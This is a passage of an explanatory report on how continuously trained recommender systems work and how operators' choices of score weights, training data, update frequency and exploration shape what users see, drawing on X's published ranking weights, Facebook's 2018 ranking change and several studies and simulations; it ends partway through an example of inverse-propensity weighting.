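# How operators of continuously trained recommender systems shape user behaviour over time

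## How a continuously trained recommender works and what its operator controls

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user based on predictions of what that user will do. Short-video apps, music services, online shops and most social networks use one. On a social network, its output is an algorithmic feed. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and needs no predictions. The operator is the company or person who can change the recommender's goals, data, updates and settings, usually the company that owns the app.

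Most large operators train their recommenders continuously. They record what users do with the recommended items and update the model on that data, at intervals from minutes to weeks. Each model's recommendations therefore supply part of the training data for later versions. When an operator changes a setting, it affects both what people see now and what the model learns next.

### One request, from pool to log

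*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the recommender of one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When a user opens the app or swipes to the next video, the app sends a request to the server. A retrieval step narrows the platform's billions of videos to several million candidates, a ranking step scores the candidates for that user at that moment, and the server sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

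Operators narrow the pool of items in stages because a large model cannot score every item in the time a swipe takes. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Instagram Reels, an early ranking stage between retrieval and final ranking has to score roughly 1,000 candidates within some tens of milliseconds. The ranking code that the social network X (2026) has published follows much the same order. These stages are not essential, however, and may be phased out. In a live test on smart speakers, Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking models behind them with one model, which its developers describe in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). Where the stages exist, an item that retrieval misses never receives a score, so the operator cannot promote it by changing how items are ranked.

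The predictions rest on a fairly simple idea, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) set out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. The system represents each user *u* and each item *i* as a list of numbers (an embedding), in the classic version 20 to 100 numbers long. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Suppose the first number in each list stood for comedy and the second for sport. For a user at (0.9, 0.2), a comedy clip at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.74 and a football clip at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.27, so the comedy clip would rank higher. In practice nobody assigns such meanings. Training finds whatever numbers best reproduce past behaviour, and current systems use large neural networks to produce and compare the lists.

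A modern ranking model predicts several actions for each candidate: how long the user will watch, whether they will like it, whether they will share it. Recorded actions of this kind are called engagement, and they do double duty, as training data and as the operator's measure of success. The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = w₁ × (predicted watch time) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

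The *w*s are the score weights, which set how much each predicted action raises or lowers an item's rank. The model learns the predictions from data, but people choose the weights. According to Luo and colleagues, the company's business goals determine the weights on the Chinese platform.

Next the user responds and the system logs the response. How much the operator can learn from the log depends on the interface. The Chinese platform fills the screen with one video that starts by itself, so users consider every recommended video at least briefly, even if they swipe it away. A shopper, by contrast, can scroll past a row of suggested products without looking at any of them. A missing response may therefore mean a lack of interest, or only that the user never saw the item, a problem De Pasquale and colleagues call exposure bias. Users also pay more attention to items near the top, whatever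 their merits. On Yandex's smart-speaker music stream, a play is rather weak evidence that anyone enjoyed the song, because the stream starts without the listener choosing an artist or a mood and continues while they do something else. Its log consists mostly of plays and skips, with occasional likes.

The operator still has to turn the log into training data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, did this. Each request carries a unique key. When a user acts, a program uses the key to match the action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, and the pair becomes one training example. Some actions arrive late, such as a purchase made days after the user first saw the item, so the system keeps unmatched records on disk until the action arrives. Training machines update one copy of the model on these examples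 and send the changed numbers, every minute or so, to the copy that serves users.

Operators update their models this quickly because predictions go stale. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ByteDance data in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* to show that accuracy drops quickly when updates stop and recovers sharply at the next update. Update speeds still vary considerably. Yandex Music delivers new model weights every 10 minutes, and the median delay between a listener's action and a live model trained on it is 45 minutes, including 15 minutes spent collecting the events of a listening session. The video service Tubi retrained its live ranking model once a day, according to *TubiFM* (2026).

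*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) defines the feedback loop as a process in which people's choices determine the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's output influences their later choices. De Pasquale and colleagues also include content creators in the loop, since they watch what gets engagement and make more of it.

### The operator's levers

The loop runs without supervision from one request to the next, but the operator has set each part of it. One setting is exploration, which means showing some items the model does not rate highly to learn how users respond to them. Without exploration, the model can underestimate a user's interest in a category indefinitely, because the system rarely shows that category and so collects hardly any data that could correct the estimate. A boost is an amount the operator adds to the score of chosen items so that they appear more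 often. A filter removes items altogether.

| Lever | What the operator sets | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Score weights | How much each predicted action counts towards rank | Whether the feed favours items people finish, like, share or argue under |
| Training data | Which actions, users and periods the model learns from | What the model treats as a sign of interest, and whose behaviour it predicts well |
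| Update frequency | How soon new behaviour reaches the model in use | How fast a passing interest turns into more of the same |
| Exploration | How many places go to items with low or uncertain predictions | Which tastes and which new creators the model can discover |
| Boosts and filters | Which items gain score, lose score or drop out | Who and what people see, whatever the predicted engagement |
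| Interface defaults | What happens when the user does nothing, such as autoplay or which feed opens first | How much people consume without choosing it, and what the log can record |

The operator's changes take effect at different speeds. New score weights, boosts, filters and defaults affect the next request, while a change in the training data takes effect only with the next model. The faster changes also affect the model after a delay, because they alter what users see and the model later trains on users' logged responses.

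An operator can return a weight to last month's value in minutes, but this does not fully undo the change, because the log still contains a month of behaviour that people produced under the other value. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms tend to adjust their weights often. A training set that covers several months therefore probably mixes behaviour produced under several different settings. An operator's performative power is how far it can change users' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

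### Three explanations for the same rise in viewing

Suppose a user in the log watches far more of one kind of content than she did a month ago. The model may have become better at finding a taste she already had, her taste may have changed, or her circumstances may have changed, such as the accounts she follows or the time she has for the app.

Suppose an app shows a user, Ana, an average of 5 climbing videos a day in the first week, 8 in the second, 12 in the third and 16 in the fourth. She watches 2, 4, 8 and 12 of them a day, so the share she watches rises from 40% to 75%. The following three histories would each produce exactly this log.

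In one case, Ana climbed at university and has always enjoyed competition footage, but equipment reviews bore her. In the first week, 2 of the 5 climbing videos show competitions, and she watches both. By the fourth week the model has learned this preference, so 12 of the 16 show competitions, and she watches those 12, though nothing about her has changed.

In another case, Ana had never thought about climbing. In the first week she watches two climbing videos a day out of curiosity. After two weeks she recognises some of the climbers, and by the fourth week she would pick a climbing video over the cooking videos she preferred a month earlier. This is a preference shift, which is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants or chooses.

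Or Ana likes climbing videos as much as before, but in the second week she starts a job with a forty-minute train ride, and a new colleague persuades her to follow six climbers. Posts from accounts she follows enter her candidate pool automatically, and on the train she lets videos play that she would have swiped away at home. Her feed would contain more climbing even if the operator had stopped updating the model in the first week.

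Real users will often be a mixture. If the app itself had suggested those six accounts, the recommender would have caused the change in her surroundings without changing her taste. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that because preferences and behaviour cause each other, a recommender aimed only at behaviour can set off a loop that changes preferences over time.

According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), once a model learns in repeated rounds, it becomes hard to tell whether the system knows its users better, the users themselves have changed, or the system has trained them into habits because those habits raise its own score. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) similarly write in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference,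 the influence of earlier exposure, or both.

One way to make progress is to split the number of videos watched into two factors, as Luo and colleagues do:

played = recommended × conversion rate

The first factor is what the recommender serves, and the second, the conversion rate, is the share of it that the user plays. The conversion rate is not a reliable measure of taste, since Ana's rises in all three histories. Luo and colleagues faced the same problem with real users. In their experiment, conversion rates rose in almost every category of video. They attributed this mainly to better matching of videos to individual users, but could not fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform as a whole.

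A cleaner test would show Ana the same random mix of climbing videos in the first week and the fourth. If the model has only got better at finding her existing taste, she will watch about the same share both times. If the share rises, her taste or her surroundings have changed. Telling those apart requires a comparison group of similar users, chosen at random, from whom the operator withholds climbing videos. New jobs and persuasive colleagues affect both groups, so a difference between the groups comes from the recommendations. The effect could still have come through accounts the app led people to follow, which the experimenter would have to check separately. Both tests require control over what users see, which the operator has and outsiders mostly lack.

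The difference between these explanations matters most when an operator reverses a decision. If only the model has changed, the operator can remove the effect by retraining it on other data. If users' preferences have shifted, the shift stays with them and will also shape the next model's training data. If users have followed new accounts, those accounts stay until the users remove them, and they would fill a chronological feed too.

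### Why intent matters less than it seems

None of this depends on the operator's intent. The log records that a user watched a video, and training normally treats that record much the same whether the video was shown because of a good prediction, a paid promotion or a programming error, unless the operator has marked such cases and handles them differently.

Some influence is deliberate. Luo and colleagues point out that platforms routinely raise the scores of influencer partnerships, sponsored videos and political messages. Much of the influence, though, is probably a by-product of a business goal. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found that X's algorithmic feed counts outrage as interest and serves more of what provoked it. A feed can do this without anyone at the company wanting angrier users. Li and colleagues argue more generally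 that ranking systems and engagement objectives can shape patterns of use even when nobody intends a harmful outcome.

Operators can also shape behaviour by mistake. The Chinese platform once tried to reduce late-night use by boosting short videos in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. Among users assigned to receive the boost, time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still higher than the control group's eight weeks later.

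## How the score weights decide what users see

The weighted sum that puts posts in order has the general form

score = Σ wₐ × P(a)

where *a* runs through the actions the model predicts, P(a) is the probability that this user will take that action on this post, and wₐ is the action's score weight. Actions that suggest displeasure, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. Where the model predicts a quantity, such as seconds of viewing, the expected quantity takes the place of the probability.

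X is the best-documented example. It released the code of its algorithmic feed, For You, on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026) and a fuller version in May. X's notes on the May version give the formula above and list 15 predicted actions, but no weights. X published the weights on 13 August, when it added the configuration it runs in production. Antipov (2026) listed them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site. The trade publication Social Media Today repeated the same figures, rounded, from Business Insider.

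### The weights from 2023 to 2026

Twitter, as X was then called, had published an earlier set of weights in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis explains that the company adjusted the weights so often that it stored them separately from the code it released that spring, so it had to publish them in an extra file. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a reading of that release, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

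X has changed its weights again since August 2026. The newest values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each code release with the help of an AI model. Most of his figures match the August ones, which makes his reading more credible, but he is the only source for the changed values.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, about December 2026 |
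|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | not reported |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | probably 5 |
| Following the author | none | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | none | 5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | none | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one weight for all three) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | see above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | see above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
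| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Mick gives a weight of 20 for replies between mutuals (people who follow each other), but does not give the basic reply weight. In August, the weight for mutuals was the basic 5 plus a bonus of 15, so the basic weight is probably still 5.

Replies have lost the most relative weight. In 2023 a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like, and Twitter added a further weight of 75 for the chance that the user would reply and the author would then respond. The ratio of reply to like had fallen to 10 by August 2026 and is about 7 in the latest figures. Copying a post's link, presumably to send it to someone outside the app, now has the largest positive weight among the common actions.

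Viewing time, by contrast, has gained weight since 2023. The 2023 formula had no term for how long a user lingers over a post, according to the Knight Institute's analysis. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the code, reports that the August 2026 configuration adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. If the prediction is in plain seconds, an expected ten seconds adds 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

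### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The likes and reports a post has already collected do not enter the sum, although they may well affect the predictions. Soon after the August release, people were claiming that a single report cancels out 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). Social Media Today likewise presented the weights as points per action. X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this misreading.

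The negative weights are large because the actions they apply to are so rare that small weights would barely affect the score. According to the developers' note, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the average probability of a like. Even with a weight of −234, the report term therefore subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds (234 ÷ 1,000 = 0.234, against 0.5).

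A term with a large weight therefore does not necessarily have a large influence. If every candidate post had the same predicted chance of being reported, changing the report weight from −234 to −2,000 would not change the order of the feed. The order depends most on the terms whose weight times probability differs most between candidates. Identifying those terms requires the predictions as well as the weights, and the predictions depend on how the users in question behave.

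### Two posts, three sets of weights

Take two posts competing for one place in a user's feed. The model expects post A to be pleasant and post B to be provocative:

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0025 |

With the August weights, and leaving all other actions aside, B wins narrowly:

A = 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.057

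B = 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 − 43.2 × 0.0025 = 0.062

With the weights Mick reports, and the reply weight still at 5, A wins comfortably:

A = 0.708 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 55.72 × 0.001 = 0.065

B = 0.708 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 − 55.72 × 0.0025 = 0.039

The user, the posts and the model's predictions are the same in both cases. Either of the two changes alone would have reversed the order. With the 2023 weights, B would have scored more than twice as high as A (0.24 to 0.11), because its extra 2% chance of a reply carried so much weight.

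Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so an increase in one weight is hard to interpret without knowing how the others changed. Mick traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release, and reads this as a growing penalty. Since August, the penalty has grown from the equivalent of about 9 replies to 11, but it has shrunk from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79 because the weight on a like rose proportionally faster.

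X also adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the sum by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. If the viewer followed A's author but not B's, B's August score would drop from 0.062 to 0.047 and A would rank higher. To keep one busy account from filling the feed, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%.

These factors don't translate directly into views. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the Knight Institute's analysis, warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience. Doubling a post's score may move it above hundreds of other posts or none, depending on how close their scores are.

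### What people value and what they reply to

The weight on replies matters because people reply for different reasons. A user may congratulate a friend on a new baby or call a senator a liar, and the log records both as replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study behind the Stanford HAI article on outrage and interest.

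In September and October 2024 the researchers recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow. Participants also answered a survey on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, from a long-established scale in psychology. A language model trained on human ratings then labelled the values each post expressed.

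The researchers estimated how much expressing each of 19 values in a followed account's post raised or lowered the chance that X would promote the post into the For You feed. They then used a rank correlation to compare these estimates with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

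People were fairly good at choosing accounts that matched their values, with a correlation of 0.302 between the values in those accounts' posts and their own. But among those same posts, the values in the ones X's algorithm promoted correlated with users' own at −0.150. The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so the negative correlation is solid for Democrats, while the correlation for Republicans is close to zero.

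Epstein and colleagues did not estimate what share of a feed conflicts with its reader's values, and −0.150 is a modest tilt, far from a feed full of posts the reader strongly dislikes. They also measured promotion only among posts from followed accounts, which excludes posts the algorithm adds from strangers. Even so, users seem to underestimate the tilt. When asked which values the algorithm promoted, members of both parties described values closer to their own than those it actually promoted.

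The tilt was towards posts expressing rule-following, security and tradition, and away from posts expressing care for others, dependability and concern for the wider world.

To explain it, the researchers looked at what participants did during the 24 hours after the feeds were collected:

| Correlation between users' values and the posts they... | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
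| liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values. They replied to a much more mixed set of posts, and Democrats were slightly less likely to reply to posts that fitted their values. This result is narrower than the one reported in Stanford HAI's article, that users engage more overall with content they disagree with.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the formula can give a rare action a large effect on the score. Suppose a user writes a few furious replies to posts about immigration. The next version of the model is trained on these replies and raises its estimate that she will reply to a similar post, say from 1% to 3%. At the 2023 weight of 13.5, that adds 0.27 to the score of every such post, as much as a 54-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like. She then sees more of these posts and replies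 to some of them, and the estimate rises again. The effect is smaller with the August 2026 weight, where the same change adds 0.10, equivalent to a 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like.

It is less certain that this happened to the Democrats in the study. The evidence on personal engagement consists of 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were about 65 replies. The researchers took the weight on replies from the 2023 file, and X may have been using a different value by late 2024. Their data also allow another explanation. Posts that were popular across X leaned towards Republican values, so the algorithm may have promoted them to Democrats because other people liked them, regardless of what the Democrats themselves did. Epstein and colleagues say their account is consistent with the data but needs a causal test.

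### The company's answer

X did not respond to the website 404 Media's request for comment, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post quoted in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He conceded that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts meant to provoke anger) and that the company knew angry replies brought people more of it. But he wrote that this was no longer true because in July X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

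*X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the July change at the time, and the change appears in the August code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, which makes the boosted weight four times the normal one, not fifteen times. The boost applies only to original posts by mutuals.

The change also keeps the weight on replies to strangers the same, so a provocative post by a stranger keeps its score and drops down the feed only as far as friends' posts overtake it. In the example above, if A came from a mutual, its August score would rise from 0.057 to 0.207, far above B's. A user with many talkative mutuals would probably notice a large difference, while someone who follows mostly journalists and politicians, few of whom follow back, would notice very little. Bier gave no data for his order-of-magnitude figure. Engadget's *Study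 finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* says its reporter's own feed suggested otherwise, which is one person's impression but illustrates how uneven the effect could be.

According to Mick, X added labels in November for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says in its description that predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that the last switch for this change is on. He also found a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the score of strangers' posts by 70% if they have unusually many reposts per like. X calls the target of this rule "negativity".

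### Facebook's turn to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had tried much the same remedy eight years earlier. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He argued that passively reading articles and watching videos did less for people's well-being than contact with people they know, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

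In 2021, Hagey and Horwitz described internal Facebook documents in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. Comments and other interactions had been declining through 2017, and Facebook also wanted to reverse that. It adopted a points system in which a like counted 1, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected.

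A long, bitter argument under a news story scored 30 points many times over. Publishers and politicians could see which of their posts now reached more people. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed this to the algorithm. Company data scientists warned in internal memos of unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and noted that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts.

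One remedy that Facebook staff proposed to make the feed healthier was to stop favouring posts that the model expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health content, but an internal memo from April 2020 recorded that Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the metric that the company had introduced to represent healthy contact.

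Facebook answered that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan division in many societies had been growing since long before the company existed. Its managers added that any ranking method will favour some objectionable posts, and that separate teams worked to limit the harm. Facebook's point about division is fair, but the documents addressed the narrower question of which posts did well on Facebook and how the people who wrote them adapted. The Polish estimate is at best suggestive on that question, because party staff have an incentive to blame an algorithm for their own tone.

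Facebook's change to a single weight provides firmer evidence that weights affect what users see. Merrill and Oremus reported in The Washington Post (*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, 2021) that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company lowered the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their overall activity on Facebook did not fall.

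### Asking users instead

Each of these companies inferred what people wanted from their behaviour, whereas Milli and colleagues (2025) asked users directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected posts for about 800 Twitter users from the top of each user's algorithmic feed and from what a chronological feed would have shown at the same moment. Participants then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

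Participants judged that 62% of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. For hostility towards the other political side, the figures were 46% and 38%. Participants also said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these posts to the political posts in the chronological feed. Across all topics, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement ranking was useful to them, but not for political posts.

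This complements the study by Epstein and colleagues rather well. A person who ranks tradition low may still enjoy reading about a royal wedding, so a mismatch in values does not prove that the feed disappointed anyone. Milli and colleagues avoided that difficulty by asking about each post directly. Their comparison is also cleaner, because each user served as his or her own control. It covers Twitter shortly before the company published its 2023 weights, and it measures reactions to single posts, which may differ from what people would say about a feed after living with it for a year. (What such feeds do to political opinions over time is a separate question, which field experiments have taken up.)

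In an exploratory part of the audit, the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other political side, so part of the improvement came from removing opponents' posts. Epstein raised the same worry about his own team's browser extension, which reorders a feed by the user's stated values. He told 404 Media that value echo chambers would be "a very scary and dark reality". An operator who replaces engagement with stated preferences still has to decide how much disagreement a feed should contain.

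### From replies to reading time

In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced another change to the signals X's algorithm uses. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes it as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes models that better predict how long a user will view a post and others that identify posts people read from beginning to end. X has not explained when these models reach users or how much they count relative to the existing signals.

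Predicting viewing time more accurately can have a similar effect to giving it more weight. A crude model predicts roughly the same viewing time for every post, so the viewing-time term adds about the same amount to each score and barely affects the order. A more accurate model might predict 4 seconds for one post and 30 for another. At 0.004 per second, that difference adds about 0.10, which is more than the entire score of either post in the example above. Viewing time could then become one of the strongest influences on the ranking, even if its weight stays the same.

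Viewing time is useful for ranking because it is available for nearly every user and every post, while most people who read a post leave no other trace. In the data of Epstein and colleagues, there was about one like, repost or reply for every 33 posts viewed, and most participants contributed none. Ranking by those actions gives extra influence to the minority who perform them, especially people who like to argue. Using viewing time would also help with the failure Bier described, in which the system treats an angry reply as a request for more, provided that operators lower the weight on replies at the same time.

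Dwell time does not show why someone kept looking. Narayanan welcomed the 2023 formula's omission of such signals because, he argued, optimising for them favours trashy content that people cannot help staring at but would never share. A user who reads an infuriating thread to the end and closes the app in disgust would count as a satisfied reader. Unlike replying, lingering takes no decision. Facebook moved from passive viewing towards active responses in 2018 because it considered viewing a poor sign of value. X is now moving partly back because active responses also turned out to be a poor sign.

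Rewarding reading time also favours long posts, because they take longer to read, and writers who notice will pad their posts. Rewarding completed reading has the opposite effect, since people finish short posts more often. An operator can balance the two or correct for length, which means choosing another weight. According to Mick, X's formula already has a term for finishing videos longer than 30 seconds, with its weight set to zero.

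It will also be hard to judge from outside whether the change has worked. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) discusses an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which average time spent on X in the United States rose by almost 40% while Instagram, YouTube and TikTok stayed roughly level. The rise began around July, the same month as the boost for mutuals and three months before Musk's announcement. The football World Cup and the American elections fell in the same period, although neither explains the whole pattern, and the analyst, Moses Sternstein, did not rule out a fault in the data. Even if the figure is right, time spent becomes a weaker sign of satisfaction once X optimises the ranking for it directly, because a feed that only got better at holding people's attention would produce the same rise.

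## How training data, update frequency and exploration change the loop

The score weights are applied to predictions, which a model learns to make from the log of what users did. That log only contains responses to items the recommender showed. If a user has never had a gardening video in her feed, the log has no record of how she responds to them, so the model has to infer whether she would enjoy one.

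Statisticians call a recommender's data "missing not at random", because which items lack user responses depends on what the system recommended earlier. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews attempts to deal with these gaps, and neither of the obvious ones works well. Ignoring unseen items when testing a model can badly distort estimates of its accuracy, as experiments with Yahoo users showed. Counting them as dislikes is also misleading, and favours models that recommend popular items over models that fit the individual.

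The model also corrects its overestimates of users' interest but not its underestimates. If it overrates a topic, it shows the topic, users ignore it and the estimate falls. It doesn't show a topic it underrates, so it gets no feedback that would raise the estimate.

### How a model loses an interest

Suppose a user would click 10% of the items she sees on topic A and 15% of those on topic B. The model knows her rate for A from a long history and has only begun to try B. It shows her B ten times. The chance that she clicks none of the ten is

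0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

So for one such user in five, the model estimates B's click rate as zero. If the model always shows the item with the highest estimate, it will show that user only A from then on. She will click 10 of every hundred items when she could have clicked 15. The operator will see a steady 10% click rate and no sign of a problem.

The operator can correct this through exploration. If it reserves 2% of the 400 places in her daily feed for B, the model gets eight more trials a day. After a week it has 56 new observations, with 8.4 clicks expected. Even counting the ten early failures, its estimate for B then has about a 75% chance of being above 10%, rising to about 97% after four weeks.

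If she clicked only 2% of the exploratory items, she would lose about 0.6 clicks a day out of 40, which seems small. But the eight exploratory places a day are shared among all the neglected topics. If there are twenty such topics, B gets one trial every two and a half days, and it takes twenty weeks to gather the evidence that one week would provide if all eight places went to B. Real models shorten the wait by using data from similar users, so if people with histories like hers click on B, the estimate for her rises too. This helps people with unusual tastes least, because few users are similar to them.

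The operator also decides what to explore. According to Mick, X shows strangers some new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, at around the 16th place in the feed. Since the latest release, it shows them only to people who read the post's language, so a post that is just a picture may not be shown to strangers this way. This exploration helps X discover new posts and small accounts, but it does much less to discover a particular user's untested tastes.

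### Training on the recommender's own output

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) asked what happens when a system repeats this loop many times. They call the underlying problem "algorithmic confounding". *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit whose developers rebuilt the experiment, defines it as training an algorithm on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced.

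The researchers simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item based on its position in the list and a nearly accurate estimate of how much they would like it. Four recommenders each used one common method: overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's contacts, or lists of numbers for users and items like those described earlier. Two more were included for comparison, one that recommended at random and one that knew every user's tastes perfectly.

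In one version of the simulation, users chose among new items for 50 steps, the recommender trained once, and users then made choices for another 50 steps. In the other, the recommender trained after 10 steps and again at each of the next 90, always on all the data so far. To measure how much users' choices overlapped, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

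After a single training, the paired users became slightly more alike than they would have been under perfect recommendations, but this difference then disappeared. With repeated training, the difference kept growing under every method except random recommendation, and users got no corresponding benefit. The worst-served users generally had the most in common with their nearest neighbour.

Users' tastes are fixed in this simulation, so changing preferences cannot explain any of the convergence. An analyst who had only the log would see users making increasingly similar choices and might well conclude that their tastes had converged.

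The comparison probably overstates the effect of retraining itself. The repeatedly trained models started from 10 steps of behaviour without recommendations, while the models trained once started from 50. A model trained only once also could not recommend items that arrived later, so its influence was bound to fade.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* uses more realistic data, drawn from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first months of data, then simulated two years, retraining at the end of every month. From the second year, they dropped data older than twelve months but kept the initial set. Each simulated user consumed as many items each day as the real person had. For each item, the user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently, mostly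 among popular items and old favourites. The researchers varied how often users relied on the recommendations, from never to always.

On the Amazon data, heavier reliance on recommendations concentrated demand on fewer items. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration and is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all sales. With the recommender that concentrated demand most, it was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. When reliance rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. For three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between users' purchases more than doubled from no reliance to full reliance.

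Last.fm changed much less. The overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%, and a simple method that recommends artists similar to those a user already plays moved some listening towards lesser-known artists. So the same loop can concentrate demand or spread it, depending on the catalogue and the algorithm the operator picks.

The paradox in the title comes from earlier research, which found that recommenders made each person's consumption more varied but the population's less so. The simulation reproduced the individual effect when the researchers compared users at the end of the two years, most clearly on Last.fm, where those who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly. But within each run, individual consumption became less even month after month. The researchers conclude that the loop reduces individual diversity over time, however much people rely on recommendations.

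That conclusion is weaker than the one about concentration. The decline followed a similar path at every level of reliance on the recommender, apparently even when users ignored it altogether. Simulated users who choose for themselves draw 40% of their options from their own past favourites, which creates a feedback loop without a recommender. The Gini coefficient also measures how evenly people spread their choices, not how many things they try. A listener who has played two artists ten times each scores 0. If she then tries ten new artists once each, her score rises to 0.5, which counts as a loss of diversity. Every run retrained monthly, so the simulation cannot show whether weekly or hourly retraining would be worse.

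### Correcting the log with weights

An operator can partly correct a skewed log by counting each response in inverse proportion to the chance that the system would show the item. Say 1,000 gardeners and 1,000 other users open an app. The system shows a gardening video to half of the gardeners, and 100 of those 500 click. It shows the video to only 2% of the others, and 1 of those 20 clicks. The raw click rate is 101 out of 520, or 19%. With weights, each gardener's click counts twice and the other click counts fifty times:

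(100 × 2 + 1 × 50) / 2,000 = 12.5%

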